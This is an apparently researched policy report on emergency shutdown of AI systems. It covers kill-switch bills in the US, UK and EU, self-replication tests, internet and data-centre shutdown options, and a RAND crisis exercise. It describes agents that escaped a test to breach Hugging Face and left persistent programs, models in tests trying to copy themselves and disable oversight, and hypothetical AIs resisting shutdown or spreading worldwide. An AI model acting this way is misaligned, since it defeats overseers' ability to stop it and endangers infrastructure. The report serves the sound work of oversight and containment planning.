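The last category is very broad. It does not require anyone to have been harmed, and a persistent error by an office agent might qualify if the agent ran on a large enough model.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

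The company could therefore wait up to a week for the secretary's answer. The bill gives the company's customers no appeal, so the utility would need a fallback mode that can last at least a week.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for a violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the model after 25 days.

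### Copies and agents outside the developer's systems

The required capabilities cover inference and access, which the developer controls. If the provider stopped inference for the utility's agent, the agent could make no new decisions. But its scheduled jobs and copied tokens would still work, and so would any program it had left on another company's machines, like the one at Hugging Face.

The bill defines AI to include software that operates autonomously by using a model, so it could cover a large developer's own agent product. It might also cover a cloud host that earns enough from reselling a model. But it would not cover the utility's harness if the utility ran the harness on its own servers.

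Copies of an AI are harder still to cut off. The bill counts an AI's gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, so the secretary could issue an order, but the developer could not carry it out on a copy running on somebody else's machine. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models might resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. A supporter of the bill at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves and disable their oversight.

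Open-weight models pose the same problem, with no way around it. Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect them, because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it (interview reproduced in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made it famous, because a covered incident has to happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. But the breach could still be covered, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they attacked. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale.

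Lieu's office says the bill also addresses the problem with Claude Fable 5, the model that Anthropic suspended in June after a US government order. That case fits the bill's definitions poorly, because researchers had gotten the model to find software flaws, and nobody reported that it had pursued a goal of its own or caused damage on the scale the bill requires.

### Where other laws put the decision

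The House bill puts the duty to stop an AI mainly on its developer. Other proposals put it on the host or the user.

| Proposal or law | Who decides | What they could stop | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Homeland security secretary, with the company carrying out the order | Inference, access or the whole AI system | In committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The company | An advanced AI model | One senator blocked its fast track on 16 September 2026 |
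| Amendment NC12, UK | Secretary of state | A data centre, or AI systems in it | A proposal to amend a bill that was in the House of Lords in August 2026 |
| AI Act, EU | The person overseeing the AI | A high-risk AI system | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 1047, California | The developer | Training, and every copy the developer controls | Vetoed in September 2024 |

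The Senate bill, written by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave companies to decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* calls the bill officially killed, but the objection only blocked unanimous consent, and the Senate could still pass the bill through its ordinary process.

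Other American proposals would give power to different officials or act at a different stage. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws. Neither proposal targets an agent that is already misbehaving on someone's network. The planned Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to the utility's needs, since it would have NIST develop ways for organisations to find, track and control agents.

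Bills before this Congress lapse if they don't pass by 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could still pass his bill before then. If it doesn't, he will be better placed in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there. President Trump would have to sign the bill unless Congress overrode him, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax.

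UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors from several parties. It would let ministers make regulations that allow the secretary of state to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. The secretary of state could do this only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

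That is a higher bar than the American one, but the cut could be much wider. A data centre may host thousands of unrelated services, and the amendment does not explicitly require anyone to weigh the harm of stopping them. It does require more preparation, including secure channels for receiving orders and regular emergency exercises. Data centres would also need a review before they reopened, and the secretary of state would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials turned off systems themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation.

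The Commons grouped the amendment with others for debate on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that members of the Lords were still proposing changes to the bill on 26 August. Clause 43 of the bill already gives the secretary of state a more general power to direct regulated companies for national security. In committee, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick proposed adding a power to make these companies remove or disable hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The added power could allow a narrower cut than closing a data centre.

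The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, focuses more on the people who work alongside an AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which is important if it controls a pump, for example. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, which developers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Article 26 requires companies to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

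None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as safety components in a water supply, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. The utility's agent may fall outside both categories because it schedules pumps to save electricity, not to keep them safe.

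California's SB 1047 dealt with disrupted services more directly than the House bill does. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a full shutdown, and to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they did so. The House bill borrows this concern but applies it when the rules are written rather than when access is cut. SB 1047 would also have required hosts, the companies running large computing clusters, to be able to shut down the resources a customer used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

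### Arguments over government power

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, wants the government to have the power to shut down an AI that threatens national security. Lieu's office says that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. A law written for the purpose might have allowed a narrower cutoff than suspending the models for everyone.

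Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they lose sales when they stop a model, while other people may bear most of the harm if they don't. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence against relying on voluntary commitments. In June, OpenAI's staff let a flagged run continue even though they had little to lose by stopping it. They may simply have misjudged the danger, but that would also be a reason to let somebody else decide.

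It is less clear that the government would act faster. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's network in under 13 hours. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The power to order a cutoff looks more useful in a longer dispute, when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act. In the first hours, the requirement to have a working switch would probably help more, and Kennedy's bill includes that requirement without the power to order a cutoff.

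Thierer's larger worry is misuse. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls a mandatory switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raises concerns about free speech. The bill provides for consultation, a report to Congress and court review. These are real checks, but the two officials the secretary must consult serve the same president, and the report has no deadline. The broad definition of a loss of control makes misuse a more serious concern. Congress could address part of this concern by allowing orders only when there is a risk of catastrophe, as the British amendment does, and by making each order expire after a few days unless a court extends it.

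Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The draft is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so drafting began before the disclosure.

Officials could also order a cut by mistake, or one wider than they realise. Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt most makers of such software. But if the software relied on a covered model, an order against the model could still stop the software, a risk TechRepublic warns businesses about. Lieu replies that the bill doesn't slow down model building and compares it to crash tests for cars, but this doesn't address customers who lose a service.

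Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and fears that the rules would put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, predicts instead that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. Neither offers evidence from AI companies. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI, but the figure doesn't show how many want the secretary of homeland security to decide when to shut it down.

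The last objection is that a switch gives attackers a new target. Reason reports that a 2010 proposal for an emergency switch over the internet failed partly because critics feared a single point of failure. The House bill avoids the most obvious version of this risk. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, and each company would carry out the orders it received.

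An attacker could still break into a company's shutdown controls or forge an order. The British amendment's secure channels and regular exercises would make forgery harder, but the American bill doesn't require either. If somebody claiming to be from Homeland Security phoned a provider, its staff would have to decide whether to cut off every customer that relied on the model.

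## When the AI is no longer in one network

The water utility owns the network and controls the accounts, so it can isolate its agent. Suppose instead copies of the agent's model were running on rented servers in Brazil, a university's computers in Germany and a hacked company's machines in Japan. The utility could still protect its pumps by refusing every outside command, but neither the utility nor the model's developer could stop the copies. Each host would have to find the copy among its own programs and cut it off. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gulf News that an AI on outside hardware might be paying for its computing, or using somebody else's without their knowledge.

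The minimum-cut calculation is also hard to do here because nobody has a map of all these networks. In addition, the disruption and the benefits fall on different people. The German university would have to interrupt its own research to protect pumps in another country.

Responders would also have to work faster than the copies spread. Suppose each copy makes g new copies a day, and responders then stop a share r of the total. The number of copies changes each day by a factor of

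(1 + g)(1 − r)

so it falls only if r is greater than g/(1 + g). If the copies double every day, g is 1 and responders have to stop more than half of them daily. At 60% a day, it would take three weeks to get from 100 copies to fewer than one. At 40% a day, the 100 copies would become about 3,800 after 20 days. This assumes that the AI never runs out of suitable machines, which some researchers doubt.

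### Amodei's forecast and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his worry that in 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large group of hijacked computers under common control). He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

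Berkowitz (2026) reported the essay on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, so the forecast period runs from March to September 2027. Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do, assuming it would be more capable than OpenAI's agents but just as badly aligned with its developer's intentions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about slowing down, but that doesn't mean he endorsed the date.

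John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that an AI takeover is unlikely anytime soon. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. He argues that few places could host today's best models because they need massive data centres to run. He may overstate the difficulty, since a single copy of a large open-weight model can run on one or a few servers with specialised chips. Providers need whole data centres mainly to serve many users at once. Still, such servers are much scarcer than ordinary computers.

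A botnet also doesn't need a copy of the model on every machine, because hijacked computers can run small programs that take instructions from a model somewhere else. A shortage of specialised servers is therefore a weaker objection to Amodei's forecast than to a forecast that every machine will run a copy. But such a botnet gives responders a better target, since they can stop the model that issues the instructions.

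Other experts doubt that an AI could take over a network as divided as the internet, and they expect defences to improve along with attacks. But the internet is less divided than it looks. In 2024, a faulty software update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Large companies can strengthen their defences quickly, but schools, hospitals and water treatment plants may need years.

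Some of the criticism concerns Amodei's position or the tone of the debate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) considers anxiety about AI rational but calls the recent conversation "absurd and irresponsible". In November, Amodei turned to proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

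### Can models copy themselves?

Laboratory tests show that models have many of the skills they would need to copy themselves. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain computing power, get hold of a model's weights, set up a copy and keep it running. The best model at the time had better-than-even odds of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Models still had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. By the end of 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

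These results are old by the standards of AI, and newer models are probably better at such tasks. But the tests measured separate skills under simplified conditions. An AI that copied itself in the real world would have to complete every step in a row, then keep paying for or hiding its computing while the owners of the machines looked for it.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about persistence than about copying. The program that OpenAI's agents left at Hugging Face and the accounts left over from the AI Security Institute's tests could both outlast the agents, but neither was a working copy of the model.

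### Shutting down the internet

If copies of the AI spread around the world, governments might consider shutting down the internet to stop them from multiplying and coordinating. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines whether this would work. He assumes that the AI is spreading globally and poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone at short notice. His other two options are to disable electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down.

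A shutdown could target the routes between networks. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it already controls.

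Disabling name lookup would probably hurt people more than the AI, although it looks like an easier target. Names exist mainly for people's convenience, and the AI could use numerical addresses instead. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, the root servers have nearly 2,000 instances around the world, and other servers store earlier answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would start to fail only after a day.

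The third approach is to disconnect the physical links. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks join, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites, connections within countries and private links between large companies would remain. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

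All three approaches are hard to apply to the internet because it has no central switch and its networks can often reroute traffic. The minimum cut between two well-connected places may include many links that belong to different owners. Operators of a company network can put the AI behind a single controlled entrance in advance, but nobody can do that for the internet.

Vermeer expects an internet shutdown to cause massive economic harm and serious harm to people, because finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of critical infrastructure all use the internet. He doesn't estimate the cost in dollars. The shutdown also wouldn't destroy the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate that work without the internet.

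Local networks could keep working because their machines can reach each other without an outside connection. The utility's control room could still command the pumps if all the shared services it needs were on site. This would also help the AI, because copies on the same local network could continue to work together, and could contact copies elsewhere when the internet came back.

### What national shutdowns have cost

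Several governments have cut their countries off from the internet, usually to suppress protests. On the night of 27 January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the main providers offline, and they withdrew about 3,500 routes within minutes. A global shutdown would be very hard, but Egypt had few providers and they all answered to one government. Even so, one provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for the first few days.

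The shutdown lasted about five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, or about $18 million a day. The estimate covered lost telephone and internet services but not the losses to tourism, call centres and online trade.

Iran's shutdown in November 2019 is better evidence about local networks. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, found that connectivity had fallen to about 5% of its usual level. Many Iranian banks and websites kept working over a national network that the government had spent years building. A country without such preparation would probably lose more services.

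An accident shows the effect on emergency services more clearly. On 8 November 2023, a failure at the Australian telecommunications company Optus cut off about 10 million customers for much of the day. The communications regulator later found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number. Optus also failed to make 369 checks on people whose calls hadn't gone through.

These figures are imperfect guides to a global shutdown and probably understate its daily cost. The rest of the world's internet was still running in each case, and so were Australia's other telephone networks. Economies also depend on the internet more now than Egypt's did in 2011. It is also hard to separate the cost of the Egyptian and Iranian shutdowns from that of the protests around them. None of these countries was trying to contain an AI, so the figures don't show whether a shutdown would contain one.

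### Cutting off data centres, networks and power

Authorities could instead cut off the infrastructure that the AI needs. Gruetzemacher writes that an AI operating worldwide would depend on data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He argues that disrupting part of the network could hinder an AI even if it continued to copy itself.

The proposal sorts incidents by how much infrastructure authorities would have to restrict. A problem confined to one data centre needs only local measures. A wider incident might justify closing groups of data centres or cloud regions, disconnecting parts of national networks and disabling robots. The last step, shutting down power and production, could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

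The response also depends on whether the AI is resisting. If many agents are interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, similar to the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. These breakers separate the systems, give people time to investigate and are easy to reset. If an AI is deliberately evading control, he recommends stronger steps that stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. He also wants systems to be disconnected if a circuit-breaker fails. Disconnecting a pump controller this way is safe only if a fallback mode starts at the same time.

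Officials would also have to remove the AI before restoring the infrastructure, because a dormant copy could start again when the power or network returned. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a limited "safe mode" for checks. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be the surest method, but he thinks governments would be unlikely to accept the cost unless the damage was already close to existential.

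These measures work only if authorities can find and control the machines the AI is using. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) concentrates on that problem. It deals mainly with planned restrictions, but one of its scenarios begins with an emergency after governments have failed to act. Governments would first respond to the emergency, then monitor computing power worldwide and possibly switch chips off or allow only approved work.

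Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting chips at the data-centre level. They give low readiness ratings to controls built into the chips and to monitoring consumer computers, meaning that neither has even a working prototype. The ratings are preliminary estimates. Even with a highly rated measure, a government might be unable to act within hours because it might lack an inventory of chips or legal authority over their owners. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how an off switch would work if people could run dangerous AI on consumer hardware.

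| Measure | Experience so far | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI workloads at one company | OpenAI did this in July 2026, but missed one version of its model at first | Finding copies at many companies that don't share records |
| Cutting a country's outside connections | Egypt and Iran did this | Whether copies inside the country could continue |
| Shutting down the global internet | None | Whether it is possible, and whether it would stop the AI |
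| Controlling chips through built-in hardware | No working prototype, according to Barnett and colleagues | Whether the controls would work and resist tampering |
| Cutting power to a region | Grid operators do this to prevent wider blackouts | Whether copies could survive on backup power or elsewhere |

The proposals also aren't fully independent. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and draws on it in his own, so their agreement that a global shutdown would be difficult is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent papers would be.

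Preparation could make a wide cut easier to justify. In the earlier expected-loss example with a harm of 10,000, backup systems that reduced the loss from a full stop from 90 to 50 would lower the threshold for using it from 6% to 2%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can get through it.

### RAND's simulated crisis meeting

Leaders would also have to work out what they were facing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a RAND exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In total, 50 people took part, including 17 current or former US government officials. They played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis.

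The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

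In the first half, participants couldn't settle on a response without knowing who the attacker was. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. It would be very hard to deter China and get its help at the same time. Participants identified some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

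Participants also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could reach them. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first, and no ready plan for working with the companies that owned it. They asked for backup systems, quick analysis of AI models, and communication channels that the AI couldn't compromise. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles, in case the software was no longer reliable.

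The exercise shows what experienced people felt they lacked, but it didn't test whether any of these things would work. The scenario also made containment look especially hard, because the AI had already spread worldwide by the time participants learned what it was. Vermeer also helped write the report on the exercise, so it isn't independent support for his paper. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may receive prepared response plans to criticise.
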